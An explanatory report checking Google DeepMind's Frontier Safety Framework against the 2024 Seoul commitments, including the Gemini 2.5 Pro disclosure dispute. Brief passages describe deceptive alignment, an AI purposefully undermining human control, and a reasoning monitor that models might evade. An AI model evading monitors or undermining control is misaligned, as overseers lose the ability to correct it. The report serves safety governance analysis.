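# Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

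## What Google promised in Seoul and what it published in reply

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a voluntary pledge by companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Sixteen companies, including Google, made the pledge on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it would detect and reduce severe risks from its models. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google's document is the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory and the maker of the Gemini models. It covers dangers such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or mount a major cyberattack.

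### The order of events

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of the framework on 17 May 2024, four days before Google signed the Seoul pledge. In the announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called the framework exploratory and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. Google was the third frontier AI company to adopt such a framework, according to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*, posted on 20 May, Tom Lue (2024), Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, offered the framework as a contribution to discussions on shared methods of risk management. He did not mention the pledge that Google would sign the next day.

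This sequence leaves it unclear what Google still had to publish after signing. The UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), says that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". On that reading, Google had nothing left to publish. But the pledge contains no such exemption. Its signatories undertake to publish a framework demonstrating how they have met the commitments, and a document of 17 May could only show in advance how Google would meet them.

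The point mattered little once Google published version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit opened on 10 February. Lue gave a technical reason for the update in an interview for Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). He said tests and safeguards had to change because models were now gaining ability while in use as well as in training, and because AI agents were emerging. Google linked the update to Seoul in its announcement, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), calling the commitments "an important step" and hoping that the new version "contributes further to that progress". The word "Seoul" does not appear in version 2.0 itself, so anyone checking whether Google kept its promise has to work out which provisions correspond to which parts of the pledge.

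### What the companies signed

The pledge is short. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes", and a few definitions. It describes the commitments as voluntary and provides for no inspector or penalty. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the UK government's press release but added that regulation would have to accompany them. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Because the commitments have no legal force, signatories can be held to them mainly through this kind of public judgement.

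The list of signatories grew to twenty just before the Paris summit. The UK government updated its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025 to add organisations that MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai.

Outcome 1, on identifying and managing risk, takes up five of the eight paragraphs:

- Paragraph I: companies assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider the results of outside evaluations as well as their own, again "as appropriate".
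- Paragraph II: they set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and they monitor how close a model is to crossing one. They should take input on the thresholds from trusted actors, explain how they chose them and give specific examples.
- Paragraph III: they state how they will find and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds, including strong security for the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.
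- Paragraph IV: they set out explicit processes for a model that meets or exceeds a threshold, and go on developing or deploying it only if the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all.
- Paragraph V: they keep investing in their ability to do all this, check whether their safeguards are adequate, and contribute to emerging standards and science.

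Outcome 2 concerns accountability and has one paragraph, while Outcome 3, on openness to outsiders, has two:

- Paragraph VI: companies adhere to paragraphs I to V, and maintain internal governance with assigned roles and sufficient resources.
- Paragraph VII: they give the public transparency on how they implement paragraphs I to VI, with exceptions for risk and commercial sensitivity. They should still share with trusted actors, including their home governments, the details they cannot publish.
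- Paragraph VIII: they explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the models' risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it.

Under the preamble, companies may change their approach over time but must explain why in public updates. Google has since revised its framework three times. The companies also affirm a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming (testing by people who try to make a model misbehave) and public reporting of a model's capabilities and limitations. Developers usually do this reporting in a model card, a document that also covers safety tests.

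Most later disputes concern a few qualifying words. "As appropriate" occurs four times in the numbered paragraphs: for assessments before and during training, for the use of evaluation results, for home governments' input on thresholds, and for confidential sharing with trusted actors. The text leaves the company to judge what is appropriate. Because paragraph VIII says "if at all", it only requires a company to explain whether and how it involves outsiders, so a company that involves none can comply by saying so. Paragraph VII lets a company withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A trade secret alone is therefore not enough, but the company again makes the judgment.

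The commitments also differ in strength. Companies "will" assess risks, set thresholds and provide public transparency, but only "should" consider outside evaluations, take governments' input and share confidential detail. A critic who accuses a signatory of breaking the pledge therefore has a stronger case if the company set no threshold or published no report than if it skipped outside testing.

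The commitments define "home government" as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, although Google DeepMind is based in London and the British press release listed the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind". The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is therefore an outside evaluator for Google. A decision to give or refuse it access to a model bears on the provisions about external evaluation and trusted actors, not those about home governments.

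### How the framework works

The pledge lets companies define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or other relevant factors, and Google chose capabilities. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), are the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to reduce that risk. To set a CCL, Google's staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the minimum capabilities it would need to do so.

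Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets a critical capability level (CCL) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. A model reaches it when it can give a person with few resources significant help with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and so substantially increase that person's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Other CCLs cover cyberattacks and machine learning research and development (ML R&D). The concern with ML R&D is that a model could speed up AI progress to a destabilising degree.

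Google then runs early warning evaluations, which measure how close a model is to a CCL. A score at or above the alert threshold means the model may reach the CCL before the next round of tests. Testers also try to equip the model with scaffolding, software that lets it use tools or work through long tasks, because the systems people later build around a model can do more than the model alone.

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* quantified the safety margin between the alert threshold and the CCL. Google aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning progress and at every sixfold rise in "effective compute", a single measure that combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power. It planned the tests so that a model would reach the alert threshold before it came within one such interval of a CCL. Google roughly estimated that a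 sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Version 2.0 gives the testing interval only as "regularly".

Once a model triggers the alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan may put deployment or further development on hold until adequate safeguards exist. Corporate bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council review and approve it. Most plans centre on two types of measure.

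Security mitigations protect a model's weights against theft, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards trained into the model. Google DeepMind recommends a level of protection for each CCL, using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. It recommends level 2 for the CBRN and cyber CCLs, level 3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI progress, and level 4 for one that can fully automate AI research at a competitive cost.

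Deployment mitigations counter harmful use of a deployed model. They include filtering, monitoring, and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. For a model that has reached a misuse CCL, Google's staff also write a safety case, an assessable argument that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Google makes the model generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate, and staff update the case after release as new evidence comes in.

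Version 2.0 also has a short section on deceptive alignment, Google's term for an AI system purposefully undermining human control. This could happen without a malicious user. Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning as a safeguard, and was still researching what to do about models able to get around such a monitor.

### Four versions in 23 months

Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework on its website. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) summarises the main additions in version 3.0, and *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) includes the change log for version 3.1.

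| Version | Date | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First CCLs, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and ML R&D |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | A recommended security level for each misuse CCL, safety cases for all of them, a first approach to deceptive alignment |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A CCL for harmful manipulation; safety-case reviews for large internal deployments of models with advanced ML R&D abilities |
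| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Tracked Capability Levels, stronger security for three misuse CCLs, a glossary |

A Tracked Capability Level (TCL) is a lower threshold than a CCL, for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google DeepMind defines two TCLs. One covers smaller-scale CBRN attacks. The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that, without added safeguards, Google could not rule out their undermining human control.

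Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported that version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026. Google continues to organise its testing around the CCL and TCL thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate CCL and TCL assessments for CBRN risks and for loss of control.

### Three questions to keep apart

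Google published version 1.0 of its framework before the pledge existed and version 2.0 before the Paris summit, so it was on time whichever version one counts.

Checking whether the framework contains what the companies agreed to in Seoul requires comparing the wording of the two texts, paragraph by paragraph. Version 2.0 is the fairest version to judge against the deadline because it was in force at the time. Later versions show whether Google has since closed gaps or opened new ones.

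To judge whether Google acted on the framework when it released models, we can look at which tests it ran, what it published about them, and whether it published this before or after the public got the model. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it had already built the framework into its procedures for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0, but this is the company's own account.

Each of these questions needs its own answer. A complete framework does not prove that anyone ran the tests before a launch. A company that wrote a thin framework and followed it exactly could still have broken its Seoul commitments, because in paragraph VI the signatories promised to adhere to paragraphs I to V, not just to their own frameworks.

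## Checking the framework's thresholds, safeguards and stopping rules against the pledge

Version 2.0 has provisions relevant to each of the five paragraphs on risk management. It is most specific about thresholds and security levels, and weakest on when Google would stop. Later versions closed some gaps but also dropped numbers outsiders could have used to check Google's decisions.

### Paragraph I: when Google tests a model

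Paragraph I is about assessing risks throughout a model's life. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set testing intervals of a sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning, and anyone who knew the compute figures could have checked whether Google kept to them. For example, if a new model used 36 times the effective compute of the last one tested, Google should have run two rounds of tests by the time the new model was finished.

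Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) sets no fixed intervals for assessing risks. It commits Google to assessing them before and during training "where appropriate", which is close to the wording of the pledge. But it does not plainly state that Google tests every frontier model before release. Readers have to infer this from the rule that a model past a misuse CCL needs an approved safety case before general release, since Google cannot apply that rule to a model it has not tested.

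Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) ties testing to changes in capability. Google assesses a new frontier model for its first external deployment, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. This is sensible because a major update should not wait three months for testing, and a full round of tests may be unnecessary after a minor one.

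Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) is the first version to explicitly put the assessment before the first external deployment. It also loosens the rules in two places. A later version of a model now needs a full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its case for accepting the risk. Google may also skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, provided an internal body would accept the remaining risk even if the model had reached a threshold.

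No edition since version 1.0 has given a date or quantity that would show whether a test is overdue. This problem is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which covers twelve developers, found that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether companies have kept them.

### Paragraph II: can anyone tell when a model crosses a threshold?

Paragraph II of the pledge calls for thresholds, reasons and examples. The definitions at the end of the pledge, in AGORA's copy, add that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

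Version 2.0 does well on most of this. Google DeepMind defined five CCLs for misuse and two for deceptive alignment, explained its choice of security level at each misuse CCL, and gave examples such as a self-replicating biological agent or an attack on critical national infrastructure. In the acknowledgements, it thanked UK AISI, METR (an organisation that evaluates AI models) and others for their input. It named no US government body there, but under the pledge the home government's input is needed only "as appropriate".

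It is harder to determine whether anyone can detect a breach. The lower Critical Capability Level for AI research is the best test case because Google once quantified it.

| Version | What speeds up | By how much | Compared with | Is potential enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | AI research at a leading lab, e.g. algorithmic progress | e.g. 3x | No stated years | Yes ("could") |
| 2.0 | AI progress | e.g. 2x | 2020–2024 rates | Yes ("can or has") |
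| 3.0 and 3.1 | AI progress | "substantially" | "historical rates" | No ("has been used") |

The 3x threshold in version 1.0 applies to algorithmic progress and the 2x threshold in version 2.0 applies to AI progress as a whole, so the lower number is not necessarily a lower bar. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which let a developer get the same performance from less computing power. AI progress as a whole also comes from using more computing power. Suppose each source normally contributes half, and a model triples the pace of algorithmic progress while computing power grows as before. Overall progress then runs at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 times its normal rate, so the two thresholds coincide. If algorithms normally contribute only a third, the same tripling yields about 1.7 times the normal rate, and the model meets the 3x threshold but not the 2x one.

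If researchers found that AI progress was running at 2.5 times the 2020–2024 rate and traced the increase to one model, that model would have crossed the version 2.0 threshold. It would probably have crossed the version 1.0 threshold too, because under the half-and-half split, algorithmic progress would be running at four times its normal pace.

Version 3.0 gives no definite answer because Google does not define "substantially" or say which years count as historical. If the baseline covered only recent years, and progress in those years had already reached 1.5 times the 2020–2024 rate, the same measurement would be about 1.7 times the baseline. The earlier figures were only examples, so Google could have disputed a borderline case, but outsiders could at least cite them in an argument.

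The change of tense also matters, because a model that could double the pace of AI progress, but that nobody has yet used to do so, would cross the threshold in 2.0 but not the one in 3.0. Taken literally, the newer wording means that a model crosses the threshold only after the acceleration has happened, so any warning would have to come from the alert threshold.

Google DeepMind reasonably argues that its own rate of progress is good evidence of what a model can do, because it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. But outsiders do not have the records of that progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some components are being automated. The framework gives no figure that readers could use to test whether an acceleration is "significant".

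The higher CCL for AI research became stricter and more concrete. In version 1.0, a model reached it by fully automating AI research at a fraction of human labour costs. Version 2.0 changed the cost condition to a competitive cost, and version 3.0 set the threshold at automating the work of "any team of researchers at Google" at roughly comparable cost. A model will probably match human costs before it falls far below them, so it would reach the newer threshold sooner.

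Google DeepMind also removed a number from the cyber thresholds. In version 2.0, one threshold was a tenfold or greater cut in the resources needed for a high-impact attack, compared with using 2024 AI tools. From version 3.0, the test is whether the model's help adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with having no generative AI at all, so help that 2024 tools already gave also counts. The new test is more sensitive in that respect, but harder for outsiders to apply.

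### Paragraph III: matching safeguards to thresholds

Paragraph III covers safeguards. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind described five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards, but did not say which levels would apply to each CCL, leaving that for later.

Version 2.0 matched security to the thresholds by recommending a RAND security level for each misuse CCL. Google DeepMind reasoned that a stolen model with dangerous biological capabilities could do great damage, but that the poorly resourced attackers it would help are unlikely to be able to steal it. For cyberattacks, it expected better defences to offset some of the harm, and treated this as a reason against more costly security.

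These levels are lower than version 1.0 might have led readers to expect. In that version, the lowest step above ordinary industry practice was already roughly equivalent to RAND level 3 or higher, whereas version 2.0 recommends level 2 for the CBRN and cyber CCLs. The levels are "generally aligned" with RAND's principles but not tied to RAND's list of concrete measures. Google also presents them as recommendations to the whole field, which is weaker than promising to apply them, although it adds that its own security may commonly exceed them.

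Version 3.1 is stronger on this point. It raises the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra measures may include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response.

The new Tracked Capability Levels bring in safeguards earlier, though *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google for not explaining how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm. The new levels also create a formal process for the risk of a model undermining human control, for which the two thresholds in version 3.0 were "illustrative only". But the new version omits the higher threshold, which covered models whose dangerous reasoning escapes monitoring.

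Google also added in version 3.1 that it may wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific safeguards, because it cannot always foresee which ones will suit more advanced models. This is compatible with paragraph III, under which companies pledge to explain how they will identify safeguards but need not provide a finished list.

The deployment safeguards changed more than the security levels did. Version 2.0 replaced the four deployment levels with one procedure, the safety case, for every misuse CCL. This extended a demanding process to all of them but removed some detail. Under the old level 2, Google would have aimed to keep incidents below a preset amount, and a red team would have had to confirm before deployment that the safeguards met their target. In version 2.0's misuse procedure, red-teaming appears only in the review after deployment.

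Google DeepMind restored it in version 3.0 as one possible form of testing before release. That version also extended the safety-case rule from general-availability releases to all external deployments. Under version 2.0, a release with significant restrictions on users or uses did not need an approved safety case.

### Paragraph IV: when Google would stop

Paragraph IV rules out developing or deploying a model if safeguards cannot keep its risk below the thresholds. This promise is awkward to apply to Google's thresholds because adding safeguards outside a model does not make it less capable, so a model past a CCL stays past it. Google therefore needs a second standard for the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. In version 2.0, that standard is a governance body's judgement that the safety case is "adequate", so the firmest promise in the pledge depends on a standard that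 Google applies at its own discretion. Other developers face the same difficulty, as METR (2025) noted that there is no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk.

The framework's wording on stopping has weakened since version 1.0. In that version, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached the evaluation threshold before safeguards were ready, "we would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. Either response was meant to ensure that any model reaching a CCL had appropriate security by that point and appropriate safeguards before deployment.

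By version 2.0, the response plan only "may involve" a hold, so a plan without one would be consistent with that wording. Google DeepMind still had the safety-case rule for deployment, but it had no such rule for development. At the Paris deadline, Google had therefore covered much of paragraph IV's promise on deployment, but not its promise to stop development.

Version 3.0 has no sentence about a hold. Instead, Google DeepMind listed criteria for when a risk is acceptable. For a model past a misuse CCL, deployment safeguards must have brought the risk down to an appropriate level, and security must reach the recommended level or one that Google otherwise judges adequate. Three features of these criteria bear on the pledge:

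- Google requires the deployment safeguards only for external deployment, "not further development". For models past an AI-research CCL, it also requires them for large internal deployments.
- In judging a release, Google may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If similar models have few safeguards, it considers the added risk from its own release likely to be low.
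- Security below the recommended level can be adequate if it matches the security of comparable models.

Google's exemption for development is defensible where the danger is misuse, because outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach and the security criterion deals with theft. But paragraph IV covers development as well as deployment, and Google describes no situation in which it would have to stop training a model because safeguards were unavailable. The open-ended alternative to the recommended security level makes such a stop even less likely.

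The comparison with rivals is harder to reconcile with the pledge, which covers the severe risks "posed by a model or system", not the amount it adds to risks that others have created. Withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available, but if two developers both reason this way, each can cite the other's weak safeguards and neither has to improve. The pledge lets companies build deployment contexts and other relevant risk factors into their thresholds. Google based its thresholds on capability alone and considered rivals' conduct later, when deciding whether to accept the risk.

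Google DeepMind tightened the criteria slightly in version 3.1 by removing the words "for example". In version 3.0, a risk was acceptable "if, for example" the conditions held, which left room for other grounds. The comparison with rivals and the exemption for development remain.

On 30 September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and limited access to it, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is evidence that Google will hold back a general launch, at least temporarily, but it doesn't show whether Google would stop developing a model, since it had already built this one.

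### The clause about other companies

In Version 2.0, Google DeepMind also attached a condition to the whole framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Version 1.0 had no such clause, so Google added it in the version that was in force at the deadline.

Tyler Johnston, who published a report card on the companies' frameworks as the deadline arrived, objected immediately. He asked sarcastically whether he had missed language in the Seoul commitments that let companies abandon their promises if others were doing worse. He also doubted that a policy with such a disclaimer could fulfil a commitment, though he would have accepted a non-binding statement of intent if Google had labelled it as one.

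Google's defence, given in its announcement of version 2.0, is that one developer's security has much less social value if the rest of the field does not follow. This is plausible for protecting weights, because Google's expensive defences do society little good if thieves can take an equally capable model from a competitor. But that is a reason for other companies to protect their models too, and it does not justify Google in ceasing to protect its own. The clause also covered all the protocols, including the tests, and the argument does not apply to those because Google learns what its own model can do whether or not anyone else runs similar tests.

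Johnston is right about the text of the pledge. Each company made its commitments unconditionally, whatever the others did. The clause used the word "may", and there is no sign that Google ever invoked it, so it is better described as a reservation than a breach. But Google still promised less than the pledge requires, because it reserved the right not to adopt its own framework.

Version 3.0 omits the clause but keeps the milder statement that Google DeepMind's measures will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Other companies' behaviour now affects particular decisions on release and security, but no longer whether Google follows the framework at all. Google still says the field as a whole must adopt the level 4 security it recommends for models that can automate AI research.

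### Paragraph V: keeping the safeguards up to date

Version 2.0 covers most of paragraph V, which deals with investment, checks on safeguards and emerging standards. Google DeepMind planned to review its safeguards periodically, drawing on misuse incidents and further testing. It used RAND's security scale, referred readers to a UK AISI template for safety cases, and listed problems it had yet to solve. The framework gives no figures on staff or spending, so readers cannot tell from it how much Google invests, but paragraph V does not require such figures.

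In version 3.0, Google DeepMind first committed to updating the framework at least once a year, after assessing both its adequacy and Google's adherence to it. In version 3.1, the company promises only that the framework will be "reviewed" at least once a year, which need not lead to any changes. An annual review is arguably the more sensible promise, since a forced update may achieve little. The weaker commitment on monitoring released models is a clearer loss. Under version 2.0, the safety case "will be updated" after deployment, but since version 3.0 it "may be updated" if monitoring shows a need.

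### Which changes Google explained

Google published every new version, so anyone can compare the texts to see what changed. The pledge also requires Google to explain its changes, which it has done inconsistently.

Google DeepMind did explain two of the largest removals in version 2.0. One was version 1.0's autonomy threshold, for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. In a footnote, Google DeepMind wrote that its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk, and that misuse of such a model called for no heightened deployment safeguards and only level 2 security. In another footnote, it wrote that it had dropped the deployment levels because the safety-case process was worth applying to every critical capability level and could also cover cases that required preventing access altogether.

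Google gave no comparable reason for dropping the numerical testing intervals, although version 3.0 explains why changes in capability should trigger a new assessment. It also did not explain why it dropped version 1.0's threshold for models that help experts develop novel biological threats. The new CBRN threshold covers more kinds of weapon, but it concerns attackers with few resources.

Flynn and colleagues explained the rewritten thresholds in version 3.0 in general terms, saying they had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that most need rigorous governance. That may explain the new focus on severe harm, but "sharpened" is an odd description of replacing "2x" with "substantially". They also said safety cases should extend to large internal deployments because models with advanced AI-research abilities can cause harm inside the company too.

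Version 3.1 was the first with a change log, in which Rijo counted six changes. It links the higher security level to insider threats and attackers outside governments. Google's website presents the tracked levels as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. The log omits the new exemption for low-risk releases and the switch from annual updates to annual reviews.

Google gave no specific reason for removing the clause about other companies, a change that critics had wanted. It also gave none for weakening and then deleting the sentence about putting development on hold, even though that sentence came closest to its promise in paragraph IV.

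## Checking governance, openness and outside testing: the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Paragraphs VI to VIII cover who inside the company is responsible, what the public is told, and what part outsiders play. The framework says much less about these points than about thresholds and safeguards, so whether Google keeps this part of the pledge depends mostly on what it does when it releases a model. The main dispute is over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out seven weeks after version 2.0 of the framework.

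### Councils, disclosure and outsiders in the framework

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three bodies that might approve a response plan: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The wording ("such as", "and/or") left open which of them would decide in a given case. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how Google was implementing the framework.

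In Version 3.0, Google DeepMind names none of them and instead gives decisions on safety cases to "the appropriate governance function". At least one council remained, since Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, still described the Responsibility and Safety Council as reviewing safety assessments across Google DeepMind's teams. Version 3.1 has a one-paragraph governance section, in which Google DeepMind says it has clearly allocated responsibilities at all levels and has escalation procedures. The outside summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this section thin because Google does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

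Paragraph VI requires Google to assign roles and resources but not to publish the details, so Google could be complying fully without the public being able to see it. However, the promise of public transparency in paragraph VII also covers paragraph VI. Version 2.0 of the framework included more public information about governance than either of its successors.

Under Paragraph VII, companies should also share the details they cannot publish with trusted actors such as their home governments. Google's equivalent is much narrower. Google "aims" to inform government authorities if it judges that a model has reached a CCL, that the model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, and that sharing would help make AI safer. These conditions will rarely all be met. Once a model past a CCL has an approved safety case, Google regards its risk as mitigated, and the clause no longer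 applies. The clause therefore provides for emergencies rather than the routine sharing described in the pledge. Companies only "should" share such details, "as appropriate", so Google's narrower policy is a shortfall but probably not a breach.

The disclosure sections of versions 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1 contain no promise to publish a model's test results. Google DeepMind says on its website that its safety reports contain full results and its model cards contain summaries, but it sets no deadline there for publishing them.

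Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing models, judging whether the framework is adequate, and checking whether the company follows it. For models, version 2.0 says Google "may" use external evaluators if it needs their expertise, and later versions say it may engage outside actors, including governments, "where appropriate". For the framework itself, Google thanked several outside organisations for their input on version 2.0. For adherence, the framework describes only internal reviews. Google could have met this part of the commitment by stating that no outsider checks its adherence, but the framework does not say so.

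### From the release to the open letter

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, claiming that it beat rival models on common benchmarks. A Google spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The spokesperson did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model.

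On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model card was missing because the model was an "experimental" release. Doshi said Google put such versions out in a limited way to collect feedback and would publish a card at the production launch. The release is hard to describe as limited because, as TIME later pointed out, Google had already rolled the model out to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

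The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long by Fortune's count and said little about safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He suggested two possible explanations, that Google had not finished its safety tests or that it now held the results back until a model reached all users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish a fuller report once per model family.

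On 28 April Google expanded the card to 17 pages, with results from specific evaluations and a mention of unnamed "third-party external testers". By then the public had been using the model for almost five weeks without these detailed results. Google had found significant progress in areas including hacking, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) later confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, though not the CCL.

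A longer technical report followed in late June, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Then, on 29 August, a campaign group released an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The press counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and the page for PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. They come from both houses at Westminster and from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and include Des Browne, a former defence secretary. They accused the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and made three demands:

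- Google should treat any publicly accessible model as deployed.
- It should publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
- It should state, for each release, which government agencies and independent testers took part and when.

A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks by UK AISI and other outside testers. Google also named some of the testers for the first time: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it conceded that UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release on 25 March.

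### Did Google assess the risks before release?

PauseAI's background paper for the letter, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accuses Google of breaking the "spirit" of paragraph I because its first safety report came weeks after the release and did not mention external testing.

The word "spirit" is accurate because paragraph I covers assessing risks, not publishing the assessment. Google says it ran its tests before release, and nobody has produced evidence that it did not. Bankston based the suggestion that the tests were unfinished on the thin model card. Without a report, though, the public has only Google's word that the tests were run before release.

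The pledge's qualifiers weaken the complaint about external testing. The letter's summary of paragraph I combines testing before deployment and input from independent evaluators into a single commitment. In AGORA's copy, these are separate sentences of different strength: companies "will" assess risks before deployment, but "should" consider external evaluations "as appropriate". It is also unclear how much external testing took place before 25 March. Google has given a date only for UK AISI. Some critics concluded that if UK AISI had no early access, probably no other outsider did either, which is plausible but unproven.

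Paragraph I applies before a company deploys a model, and the pledge has no exception for experimental versions, so Google's "experimental" label does not exempt the release. The label did matter under version 2.0 of Google's own framework, which required an approved safety case only before "general availability", defined as public deployment intended for production use and without significant restrictions. An experimental release fell outside that definition however many people used it. Google could therefore have followed its framework while releasing a model to the public in a way the pledge covers. The loophole probably made no practical difference here, because Google found that the model had not reached a CCL and therefore needed no safety case.

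### Did Google explain the role of outsiders?

PauseAI makes a more serious charge, that Google "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII by not stating whether governments were involved in testing, even after reporters asked.

Companies "will" explain how outsiders take part, so the duty is firm. Unlike paragraph VII, it has no exception for commercially sensitive information. Google would have met it by saying that no government had tested the model before release. It turned out that the British government had not.

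In Google's defence, paragraph VIII refers to "the process of assessing the risks of their AI models and systems", which could mean a general account of the company's methods, not a list of testers for each model. On that reading, the framework's sentence about external evaluators was a limited explanation, but it covered only what Google "may" do, not what it does. The expanded card of 28 April confirmed that outsiders had taken part but left open whether any government was among them. Google answered that question only in August, more than four months after Fortune had asked it. Paragraph VIII sets no deadline, so "explicitly violated" is a little too strong. Even so, Google's refusal to answer a direct question is hard to reconcile with its promise to explain, and of all the charges, this one has the best support in the text.

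### Was the safety report late?

Press accounts of the letter described the pledge as a promise to "publicly report" capabilities and risk assessments, which combines two separate provisions. The words "publicly report" come from the preamble's list of good practices and apply to a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Paragraph VII covers openness about risk assessments. Google published benchmark claims about capabilities on release day, but didn't describe limitations and safety tests until it released the model card.

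Neither provision sets a deadline for reporting, and people who discussed the letter online disagreed about whether Google had kept its commitment. Google's defenders argued that it had reported as promised, and that the pledge does not mention the day of deployment. One thought allowing a month after release would be better policy anyway, since a release-day deadline could lead staff to rush their evaluations. Others replied that anyone reading such a promise would expect the report in time to be useful, most naturally at release, and that Google could have written "within two months" into its commitment if it had wanted a delay.

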